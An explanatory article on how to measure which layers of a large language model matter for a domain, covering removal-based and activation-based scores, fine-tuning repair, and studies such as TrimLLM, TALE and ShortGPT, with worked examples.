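# Which layers of a large language model matter for a domain, and how to measure it during fine-tuning

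## Transformer layers, domain fine-tuning and three meanings of importance

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a sequence of layers that have the same design but different weights. Developers adapt a general model to a field such as medicine, law or finance by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller body of text from that field. The adapted model normally keeps every layer of the original, but it may not need them all. Knowing which layers matter most for the field could help developers decide which to remove, and a model with fewer layers takes less memory and runs faster. It could also help explain how a model stores what it has learned, since different fields might depend on layers at different depths.

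In *TrimLLM*, Hu, Rosing and Zhang (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 22.4 to 54.6 percent. In another run, they removed a piece of a layer after every pass through the training data until half of the model remained, and this smaller model scored 53.1 percent. The removed half may have held little of use to medicine in particular, or it may be unnecessary for almost any single task.

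### The residual stream and the removal of a layer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as a set of parallel columns, one per token, each with 12 to 96 or more layers. A token enters its column as a vector, a list of d numbers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to this vector. Jurafsky and Martin call the running vector the residual stream and credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

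A layer, which many papers call a block, consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token it forms a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, with the largest weights on the tokens most relevant to it. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron"; the textbook's word is "feedforward") is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the computation runs as follows, leaving out a rescaling step before each sublayer:

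u = x + Attention(x)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

The two additions together amount to x′ = x + F(x), where F(x) is everything the layer adds. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, start from the same rule in their study of layer removal. In a model with n layers, the vector at the top of the stack is therefore the starting vector plus n contributions:

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

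Removing layer i means setting Fᵢ to zero, so layer i+1 receives the vector that layer i would have received. The model still runs because every vector in the residual stream has the same length d. If layers replaced their input with F(x) instead of adding F(x) to it, setting F to zero would mean the next layer received only zeros.

A model can still run after layer i is removed but produce nonsense. Layer i+1 was trained on inputs that contained Fᵢ, so removing Fᵢ alters its input and, in turn, the input to every later layer. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) give a first approximation of the damage. The missing contribution passes through all the later layers, which can amplify, rotate or cancel it, and only what reaches the final vector affects the prediction. A layer that adds very little may therefore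 matter a great deal if later layers build on what it adds.

### Fine-tuning, perplexity and accuracy

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536. The 8 is the rank of the update ΔW, and it limits how complicated a change training can make. Since ΔW stays separate from W, we can measure afterwards how much training changed each layer.

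Both methods usually minimize the same quantity. At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the average over T positions as

Loss = (1/T) · Σ −log p(next token)

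Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A rise in loss of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

A model may predict medical prose well and still answer medical questions badly, which is why studies of specialized models mostly report multiple-choice accuracy. The usual procedure counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The resulting score means little without the chance level, which Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, define as the expected score of a random predictor. MedMCQA questions have four options, so chance is 25 percent. LLaMA-7B scored 22.4 percent before fine-tuning, no better than guessing, so nearly all of its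 later ability on this test came from fine-tuning. The half-size model scored 28.1 points above chance, about 95 percent of the 29.6 points that full fine-tuning achieved.

A domain is a field of knowledge, such as medicine, while a task is one dataset with one way of scoring, such as MedMCQA. Most studies measure tasks, so a conclusion about a domain needs results from more than one task.

### Necessity, plasticity and what training can replace

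Researchers call a layer "important" in at least three senses, each of which requires a different experiment. They may mean that the model currently relies on the layer, that fine-tuning changes the layer a lot, or that a model could not learn the domain without it.

Abbes and colleagues use the name necessity for the model's reliance on a layer. For a layer ℓ, a model M and a task t, they define it as

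N(ℓ) = Loss(M without ℓ, t) − Loss(M, t)

with no retraining after the removal. They compute it on the pretrained model, but the same subtraction works on a model during or after fine-tuning, and the answer may differ, because it describes a different model. One can also use accuracy in place of loss, provided that the model has some accuracy to lose. Hinostroza and colleagues warn that their accuracy-based score is ill-defined for a model that does worse than a random predictor. LLaMA-7B on MedMCQA before fine-tuning is such a case: no removal could show which layers held its medical skill, since the test detected none.

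Plasticity is the amount by which fine-tuning changes a layer's weights. Abbes and colleagues measure it on the LoRA addition:

P(ℓ) = ‖ΔW(ℓ)‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. A large value shows that training changed the layer a lot, but not that training could only have made the change there. In the transformers of up to 14 billion parameters that Abbes and colleagues examined, more necessary layers tend to change less.

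The third meaning of importance depends on what a model can learn without the layer. A layer is dispensable after training if a model fine-tuned without it performs almost as well as one fine-tuned with it. Both models must be trained because fine-tuning improves the intact model too. *No Free Swap* (2026) makes this comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. LoRA training lowered the intact model's perplexity from 23.5 to 17.3. Comparing the trained, shortened model with the untrained original would have counted that whole improvement as recovery from the removal. Measured against the trained intact model, LoRA repaired 60 percent of the damage from removing one layer and 48 percent of the damage from removing three.

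Fine-tuning can make up for a poor choice of which layers to remove, up to a point. Hinostroza and colleagues removed the layers whose removal reduced accuracy least, the layers that changed the direction of their input least, or layers chosen at random, and then trained each shortened model with LoRA. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the chance level and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, the accuracy criterion scored 60.5 and the direction criterion 59.6, and random removal was competitive with both. With half removed, the accuracy criterion scored 42.2, the direction criterion 31.2 and random removal 20.5. So a layer hardly needs low necessity to be dispensable when the cut is small, but when half the layers are removed, as in the MedMCQA example, the choice of layers makes a large difference.

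Which layers are best to remove also depends on whether the model is repaired afterwards. In four models, Su and colleagues tried removing every combination of up to six two-layer groups (up to four groups in Qwen3-14B), both with and without a repair. The repair was a linear map fitted to imitate the missing layers, which requires no training. When four or more groups were removed without repair, the best set always consisted of two or three separate stretches of layers. With the repair, it was a single block, or a block and one other stretch. The repair is much simpler than fine-tuning, so this pattern may not carry over. But if even a linear map changes which layers are best to remove, there is little reason to expect a ranking made without fine-tuning to stay optimal with it.

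A four-layer toy model with invented numbers makes the differences easier to see. Its loss on the domain is 2.00 before fine-tuning and 1.20 after fine-tuning with all layers in place.

| Layer | Necessity: rise in loss on removal, without training | Plasticity: size of the weight change | Loss after removal and then fine-tuning | Rise over 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.2 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
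| 2 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

From most to least important, the layers rank 1, 2, 4, 3 by necessity; 4, 3, 2, 1 by plasticity; and 1, 3, 4, 2 by final loss when the layer is removed. Removing layer 3, the least necessary, leads to a final loss of 1.50. Removing layer 1, the least plastic, leads to 1.90, hardly better than before training. The best layer to remove is layer 2, even though before fine-tuning the model depended on it more than on layers 3 and 4. Perhaps neighbouring layers can learn to do what layer 2 does, while layer 3 does little until fine-tuning, when it learns something that the other layers can't.

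The table only covers removing one layer at a time. Layers 2 and 4 might each be dispensable because the other can compensate for its loss, in which case removing both would considerably harm performance. Removing half of a model's layers therefore requires knowing whether those layers are dispensable as a set, which single-layer scores cannot show.

Hu and colleagues' experiment involves more than one of these senses. Their best-performing procedure chooses what to remove mainly by necessity, which they remeasure after each round of training. Their result at half size, however, concerns what the model can spare after training.

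### The hypothesis of layer-wise specialization

Removing layers and then fine-tuning predates today's large models. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) tested 12-layer versions of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They removed layers mostly by fixed rules (from the top, from the bottom, from the middle, or every other one) and fine-tuned the rest for three passes through the data on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They noted that removing a layer from between two others gives the later one input unlike what it was trained on, and hoped fine-tuning would repair the mismatch. Removing the top six layers lowered BERT's average score by 2.91 points and XLNet's by 1.81. Removing the bottom layers reduced performance the most.

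Removing layers hurt performance on some tasks much more than on others. Without its top six layers, BERT lost 0.72 points on detecting duplicate questions and 7.84 points on detecting paraphrased sentences, although the two tasks require nearly the same skill. The duplicate-question task has 363,846 training examples and the paraphrase task has 3,668, so the gap may reflect how much training the shortened model received more than any difference between the tasks themselves. Most of the removal rules also fixed in advance which layers would go, so the study provides better evidence about how many layers a task needs than about which ones.

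Hu and colleagues took the idea that particular layers hold particular knowledge from model editing, which looks for the weights behind a single fact in order to change it. They cite work by Mor Geva, Kevin Meng and others as evidence that the middle layers contribute most to domain knowledge, and that within a layer the MLP sublayer handles most of the recall of facts while attention is less specialized. They therefore proposed layer-wise specialization, the hypothesis that the importance of each layer, and especially of each MLP sublayer, varies with the domain. If so, a developer can drop the layers that are unimportant to the target domain while fine-tuning on it.

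Evidence about where a model stores single facts may not show that different fields depend on different layers. If facts about drugs and facts about contracts both sit in the middle MLP sublayers, then the same layers matter for medicine and for law. In the formal version of their hypothesis, Hu and colleagues posit that for each task, some subset of the attention and MLP sublayers, kept in their original order and fine-tuned, can closely approximate the full model's outputs. That subset could be the same for every task. The 53.1 percent result on MedMCQA supports the existence of a sufficient subset, but it doesn't show whether medicine and law need different ones.

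If layers are specialized in the stronger sense, and not just redundant in general, rankings from two medical datasets should agree with each other more than either agrees with a ranking from a legal dataset, and the gap should exceed the variation between two samples of the same dataset. The comparison has to use the same type of task throughout. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that shallow layers dominate when the measure is likelihood or retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation. A medical test that requires reasoning and a legal test that requires recall could therefore produce different rankings because of the task type alone.

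If a model trimmed for medicine did poorly on legal questions, that would be weak evidence that layers specialize by domain, because fine-tuning on one field can erode a model's other abilities even when no layers are removed. A stricter test would strip one model of the layers that a medical ranking marks as unimportant, strip another of the same number chosen by a legal ranking, and then give both identical medical training. The first model should do clearly better on medical questions if layers specialize by domain, and the two should score about the same if the removed layers are generally redundant.

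## Scoring a layer by removing it

Any test of specialization needs a ranking of the layers, and the most direct way to get one is to remove each layer in turn. The tester first records the full model's loss or accuracy on a calibration set, a small sample of text or questions from the target task. They then remove one layer, measure the loss or accuracy again on the same data without retraining, and restore the layer before removing the next.

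Scoring N layers by removal on T calibration examples takes N × T runs of the model, plus T for the full model. Repeating the scan after each permanent removal takes more runs. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated it while removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, which took 1.1 to 7.7 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset. They estimate that removing half of the 70-billion-parameter version would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two faster GPUs.

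### Three removal scores

Necessity, as defined earlier, is the rise in loss after removing a layer. It reflects even the smallest changes in the probability of the correct tokens, so two layers almost never get exactly the same score. It also works on a model that can't yet answer any of the test questions. However, removing a layer can raise the loss noticeably without changing any answers, which are usually what the developer cares about.

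Accuracy measures answers directly, but the same drop means different things on different tests. A model that falls from 35 to 25 percent on four-option questions has lost everything it knew, while a model that falls from 90 to 80 has lost little. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore compute the share of above-chance accuracy that a removal destroys:

R(ℓ) = 1 − max(A′ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

Here A is the accuracy of the full model, A′ is the accuracy without layer ℓ, and r is the chance level. A layer scores 0 if removing it doesn't change accuracy and 1 if removing it reduces accuracy to chance. The score is negative if the model is more accurate without the layer.

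Hu and colleagues use a different formula in TrimLLM, which they call calibration scanning:

s = (100 − a) / ((1 + δ²) + (1 + δ)a)

In this case a is the accuracy after removal, in percent, and δ is a small positive constant. When δ is close to 0, the formula reduces to (100 − a)/(1 + a). Suppose that a model scores 82 percent on four-option questions, and that removing three different layers leaves it at 80, 78 and 20 percent:

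| Accuracy after removal | Points lost | Chance-corrected score R | TrimLLM scan s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 0.04 | 20/81 = 0.25 |
| 78 | 4 | 0.07 | 22/79 = 0.28 |
| 20 | 62 | 1.00 | 80/21 = 3.8 |

As a rises, the numerator of s shrinks and the denominator grows, so the layer whose removal leaves the highest accuracy gets the lowest score. Ranking layers by s therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but reversed. The spacing between scores is different, because a drop in accuracy from 80 to 78 percent adds 0.03 to s, while a drop from 20 to 18 percent adds 0.5. This doesn't affect Hu and colleagues' choices, since they only ever drop the layer with the lowest score, but it would distort any average of scores across datasets. The formula also leaves out the full model's accuracy and the chance level. On four-option questions, accuracies of 20 and 25 percent both amount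 to guessing, yet they give scores of 3.8 and 2.9.

For one model and one dataset, R and s nearly always identify the same layer to drop, because both depend only on accuracy. The choice between accuracy and loss matters more than the choice between R and s.

### Ties, and models that are guessing

Accuracy on 100 questions can only move in steps of one percentage point. If most single removals change only a few answers, several of the 32 layers will get the same score. A removal can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose it lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.70 to 0.45 while no other option exceeds 0.30. The model still answers correctly, but its loss on that question rises from 0.36 to 0.80. Two layers with the same score may also affect different questions. Removing one might cause five errors in anatomy, while removing the other might cause five in pharmacology.

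Hu and colleagues break ties by comparing the size of the layers' activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. A larger calibration set would reduce the number of ties, but scoring would take proportionally longer.

A more serious problem arises when the full model does no better than chance, as with LLaMA-7B on MedMCQA before fine-tuning. The denominator of R is then zero, so R is undefined. R is also unreliable when the model is only slightly above chance. If the model gets 27 percent on four-option questions, removing a layer might lower its accuracy to 26 percent, giving R = 0.5, or raise it to 28 percent, giving R = −0.5, and either change could be luck.

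The TrimLLM formula still produces a number when the model is guessing, which makes the problem easier to miss. Hu and colleagues run one scan before any fine-tuning to decide which layers to train. On MedMCQA, the model is still guessing at that point, so the resulting layer ranking may be largely noise. Their later scans don't have this problem because the model has learned some medicine by then.

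### Removing sublayers instead of whole layers

The same scores work for sublayers. When an attention sublayer is removed, the MLP sublayer after it receives the layer's original input. When an MLP sublayer is removed, the layer outputs its input plus what attention added. Hu and colleagues rank sublayers, so a scan of LLaMA-7B has to test 64 candidates instead of 32. Ties are also likely to be more common, because each removal takes out less of the model. But a developer can then drop an MLP sublayer and keep the attention sublayer beside it. In LLaMA-7B, an MLP sublayer has about 135 million weights and an attention sublayer about 67 million, so dropping the MLP sublayer saves about twice as much memory.

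The score of a whole layer is not the sum of its attention and MLP sublayer scores. The MLP's input includes the attention output, so removing attention also changes what the MLP adds.

On the question-answering tasks they tested, Hu and colleagues ended up dropping significantly more MLP than attention sublayers from LLaMA-7B. They take this as evidence that domain knowledge is stored in the MLP sublayers, presumably because a medical model can do without those that hold other kinds of knowledge. The count alone doesn't establish this, because the same pattern would appear if MLP sublayers were easier to remove on any task.

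### Why single-layer scores do not add up

As noted earlier, single-layer scores can't show whether several layers can go together. To put a number on the problem, let N(i, j) be the rise in loss when layers i and j are both missing. The interaction between them is

I(i, j) = N(i, j) − N(i) − N(j)

If the effects of removal added up, the interaction would be zero for every pair. Suppose instead that layers 10 and 20 both add the information that warfarin is an anticoagulant, and that one copy is enough. Removing either layer alone raises the loss by only 0.05, which makes each look unimportant, but removing both raises it by 1.00, so the interaction is 0.90. The interaction can also be negative. If layer 10 adds something that only layer 20 uses, and layer 20 does nothing else, removing either one might raise the loss by 0.50. Removing both would also raise it by 0.50, because neither layer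 is useful without the other, so the interaction would be −0.50.

Hinostroza and colleagues compared two ways of choosing eight layers to remove from Mistral 7B, an open model, using a set of mathematics problems called MathInstruct. When they scored all the layers once and removed the eight with the lowest scores, accuracy was 0.22. When they removed one layer at a time and rescored the rest after each removal, they removed a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44.

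The scores also changed across the repeated scans as layers were removed. Layer 17 was moderately important at first and became highly important once later layers were removed. Layer 23 had a negative score because removing it raised accuracy by about 25 percent. Several other layers also had negative scores, but these became neutral or positive after layer 23 was removed, which suggests that those layers reduced accuracy only in combination with it. Layer 31 became less important, and Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that it had been offsetting the harmful effect of layer 23.

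The difference can be larger still. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the full LLaMA-3-8B scores 82.0 percent. After Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the model in one step, it scored 52.2, close to guessing. When they scanned again after each removal, it scored 84.0. Scanning again doesn't always help. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the likeliest continuation of a text, it scored 74.5 percent after removal in one step and 71.5 after stepwise removal.

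One reason is that stepwise removal is greedy, because it takes the best single step each time and never goes back. It tends to miss a pair like the one in the second example above, where removing the first layer appears to do a lot of harm but removing the second would then do no more. Removing eight of 32 layers greedily takes 228 tests, while testing every possible set of eight would take about 10.5 million. For similar reasons, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses single-layer removals only to diagnose what breaks, and does not claim that the effects add up when several layers are removed.

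### TALE: greedy removal without retraining

Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, build a complete method out of repeated removal. TALE, which stands for Task-Aware Layer Elimination, needs a set of 500 to 1,500 questions from the target task and works as follows:

1. Measure the full model's accuracy on these questions.
2. Remove each remaining layer in turn, measure accuracy, and restore it.
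3. Permanently delete the layer whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened model.
5. Stop when even the best removal would take accuracy more than 8 percent below that of the full model.

The search produces a series of progressively shorter models. Naim and colleagues report the most accurate one and the shortest one that still roughly matches the full model. The search involves no training. On a single A100 GPU, it took about one hour for tasks with one-token answers and about three hours for mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution.

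The experiments covered five models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Lucie 7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) and nine benchmarks on science questions, general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. In almost every case, the most accurate shortened version of a model matched or beat the full model, though many of the gains were small. Removing five layers from LLaMA 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on easy science questions from 89.0 to 90.4 percent, and removing one layer raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, from 48.8 to 53.8 percent.

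The most striking gains were on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of school mathematics problems with more than five premises each. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 39 percent with all its layers and 59 percent without its third. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 18 points when two layers were removed, and Mistral 7B gained nine. Naim and colleagues concluded from gains of this size that some layers hurt performance on particular tasks, and that removing them can be as useful as adding capacity.

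Some of the other results are weaker evidence about layers than they seem. On Winogrande, which asks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, the full LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 53.8 percent, while guessing would score about 50 percent. The model matched its original score with 12 of its 32 layers removed, but removing layers could not have lowered that score by much.

### A harmful layer or a change in answer format

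A model can fail a mathematics problem because it can't solve it or because it doesn't give the answer in the format the scoring program expects. Removing a layer could help with either. In the GSM8K-Hard tests, Naim and colleagues told the model to show its full reasoning and put the final number at the end after a row of hash marks. They also cut off every response at 200 tokens, so a correct solution that ran longer would lose its final line and count as wrong. If removing its third layer makes LLaMA write shorter solutions or follow the required format more often, its score would rise even if it got no better at mathematics.

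Naim and colleagues use two evaluation protocols, partly to show that their gains don't depend on one scoring method. Decoder Eval has the model write a response and extracts the answer from it. LM-Eval, a widely used testing framework, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, so on multiple-choice tests a badly formatted response can't lower the score. The same model can score very differently under the two protocols. On Winogrande, LLaMA 3.1 8B scores 53.8 percent under Decoder Eval and 75.9 percent under LM-Eval. Evidently, the model often assigns the correct option the highest probability but fails to give that answer when it has to write a response.

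Under LM-Eval, TALE still improves LLaMA on all four multiple-choice tests reported, by 3 to 5.2 points. Formatting can't explain these gains, though some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many candidates on a limited sample. Under Decoder Eval, some gains almost certainly come from formatting. Lucie 7B scores 13 percent on MMLU with all its layers and 54 percent with eight removed. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the full model must often fail to give a valid letter or strongly favour wrong ones.

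For the mathematics result, the two protocols settle less. GSM8K problems have no options to compare, so the model has to write a solution under LM-Eval as well. The gain there, from 43 to 58.5 percent, shows that the effect doesn't depend on one prompt or one scoring program. It leaves open whether the shortened model reasons better or just presents its answers better. Other results in the paper bear on this more directly:

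| LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems | Full model (%) | Best shortened model (%) | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset, no examples in the prompt | 39.0 | 59.0 | 1 |
| Hard subset, no examples, different data split | 15.1 | 37.1 | 1 |
| LM-Eval, no examples | 43.0 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Hard subset, eight worked examples in the prompt | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 42.7 | 50.9 | 2 |

Eight worked examples raise the full model's score to 60.7 percent, slightly above what it reaches without its third layer, and removing a layer no longer helps. The examples show the model how long a solution should be and how to end it but teach it no new arithmetic, so the simplest explanation is that most of the 20-point gain comes from the form of the answers. Shrestha and colleagues provide some independent support. Under their test conditions, the same model with all its layers scores 79.3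 percent on GSM8K, though their test also includes easier problems.

But a smaller effect unrelated to format may remain. Removing two layers after fine-tuning still adds eight points, even though training on the task should teach the model the expected format. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, removing one layer adds five points even with worked examples in the prompt. Naim and colleagues suggest that some layers lose information about the correct answer as it passes through the model. They estimated how much of this information each layer's output contains and found sharp drops at several layers. TALE removes some of these layers but not others, and removing all of them makes the model perform very poorly, so a drop in information doesn't by itself show that a layer is harmful.

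A cleaner test would not require the model to write out a solution. Shrestha and colleagues designed one to find out why removing a layer lowers performance. They gave the model 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of its answer, which had to be a single digit. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B considerably lowered both the accuracy and the probability of the correct digit, so those removals damaged arithmetic itself. One shortened model set up a word problem correctly and then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, without a matching fall in its task scores. Running the same test on LLaMA without its third layer would show whether its arithmetic had actually improved.

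The answer format probably also affects how much performance falls when a layer is removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* tested Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, and found that removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most six points, or eight with a scoring rule based on cross-entropy. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing a critical layer lowered performance by 60 to 80 percent on other mathematics benchmarks. The tests differ in more than format, but a written solution has many steps, and an error in one can make the final answer wrong.

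### Compensation by later layers

A removal score can also be low because later layers partly make up for what is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models recalling facts. Disabling one attention sublayer caused another to change its output to compensate, though only a few of the later sublayers were affected. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

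Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in models running normally. They compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the average similarity between adjacent layers was around −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one added. The MLP sublayers do most of the undoing. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern.

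To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted it, as a removal test does, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the deleted contribution instead, especially early in the model. They caution that such inputs never occur in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible.

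For example, suppose a layer adds 10 units in some direction and the next layer normally subtracts 3, leaving 7. When the first layer is removed, the next layer adds 2 instead. The removal test then measures a change of 5, from 7 to 2, although the removed layer contributed 10.

Whether 5 or 10 is the right measure of the layer's role depends on why the next layer changes its output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation comes from a response that is always active, not from a backup that starts when something is removed. They varied the strength of a signal inside models from four families while the models judged factual statements. In 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined, the response followed a straight line, equal to a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of the signal. Removing the signal moves the model to another point on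 the same line. In the example above, the next layer's response is 2 minus half of what the first layer adds, which gives −3 when the first layer is present and +2 when it is absent. They studied individual neurons and directions, so their result may not extend to whole layers.

On their account, the removal score correctly measures the layer's net effect, which is all a developer needs if the only goal is a smaller model. The score is less useful for locating a model's medical knowledge, because a layer can contribute a good deal of that knowledge and still score close to zero if a later layer offsets the loss. Removing both layers can reveal such cases. If this reduces performance by much more than the sum of the two individual scores, at least one of those scores understated its layer's contribution.

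## Scoring a layer from its activations

A tester who records the residual stream before and after each layer can score all the layers from one ordinary run per calibration example, whereas removal tests need a separate run for every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues took about nine minutes on average to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B this way, compared with 4.6 hours when they scored layers by accuracy after removal.

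Activation scores also need only plain text, without labeled answers, and they produce a ranking even when the model's accuracy is no better than chance. However, they measure how much a layer changes the vectors passing through it. A developer wants to know how much worse the answers get without the layer, and the two can differ widely.

### The cosine score

The most common activation score compares the direction of the residual stream before and after a layer. If x is the vector that enters layer i for some token, and x′ = x + F(x) is the vector that leaves it, the score is

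C(i) = 1 − average of (x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and the average runs over all tokens in the calibration set. The fraction is the cosine similarity of x and x′, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0, and one that turns the vector by a right angle scores 1. Vectors of two numbers show how the score behaves:

| Vector entering | Layer adds | Vector leaving | Cosine similarity | Score |
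|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (−1, 1) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (40, 30) | (−1, 1) | (39, 31) | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | 1 | 0 |

Adding (−1, 1) to a vector ten times as long gives a score about a hundred times smaller. For small changes, the score is roughly the squared length of the part of F(x) perpendicular to x, divided by 2‖x‖². The part parallel to x drops out, which is why doubling the vector scores 0. Saikumar and Varghese (2025) point out in *GatePrune* that a score near 0 therefore doesn't prove that a layer added little. Doubling the vector still has an effect, because whatever later layers add then turns it only about half as far.

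Two papers made this kind of score popular. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) called it Block Influence, computed it on passages from books, and removed the lowest-scoring layers. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of LLaMA 2 13B lowered its accuracy on MMLU only from 55.0 to 52.2 percent. Performance fell much more on tasks that require writing. Removing about 27 percent of LLaMA 2 7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 45.4 to 44.0 percent, but its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

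To choose which layers to remove, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a run of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors point in nearly the same direction. They reasoned that if the vectors change slowly from layer to layer, the layer after the removed run will receive almost the input it was trained on. They converted the cosine similarity into an angle and divided it by 180 degrees, so the first row of the table would give 16/180, or 0.09. They used only the last token of each text, since only its vector depends on the whole text. After a little fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its MMLU accuracy collapsed, but removing any layers lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

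Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Hinostroza and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, but removed layers one at a time according to accuracy instead of cosine score. After losing 22 percent of its layers, the model still scored over 75 percent on HellaSwag, which Gromov and colleagues had counted as a reasoning task. It lost little accuracy on GSM8K after losing two layers. So reasoning probably seemed to need every layer at least partly because the cosine score was a poor guide to which ones to remove.

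### TrimLLM's activation-norm score

The activation score that Hu and colleagues use, mainly to break ties, works differently. The activations of sublayer i form a matrix xᵢ with one row per token and one column for each of the d numbers in a vector. The score is

s(i) = 100 · min‖xⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

where the bars now stand for the Frobenius norm and the minimum is over all remaining sublayers. If three sublayers have norms of 50, 100 and 200, they score 100, 50 and 25. TrimLLM drops the lowest score first, so the sublayer with the largest activations goes first.

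Hu and colleagues base this choice on the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions its rows span. They assume that a specialized task needs only a few directions, so a high-rank matrix would contain a lot of general information that a specialized model can do without. The choice may seem backwards to readers who expect large activations to matter most.

They don't compute the rank itself. A common substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each of its independent directions. Because singular values are expensive to compute, Hu and colleagues replace the nuclear norm with the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values but can be calculated directly from the entries. Small diagonal matrices, with the listed numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere,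 show what this substitution does:

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| diag(1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| diag(10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The Frobenius norm is 2 for both diag(2, 0, 0, 0), which has rank 1, and diag(1, 1, 1, 1), which has full rank. The nuclear norm distinguishes them, with values of 2 and 4. But both norms are larger for diag(10, 0, 0, 0) than for either of these matrices, even though it has rank 1, because scaling a matrix changes its norms but not its rank. Using its score, TrimLLM would drop this matrix's sublayer first, although by Hu and colleagues' reasoning it should keep that sublayer.

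Real activations may resemble that last matrix. Hu and colleagues themselves assume that most entries are small and a few are very large. A few huge entries can raise the Frobenius norm a great deal while adding very few directions. These entries may also do little to change what the next layer computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer rescales its input vector, so its computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length.

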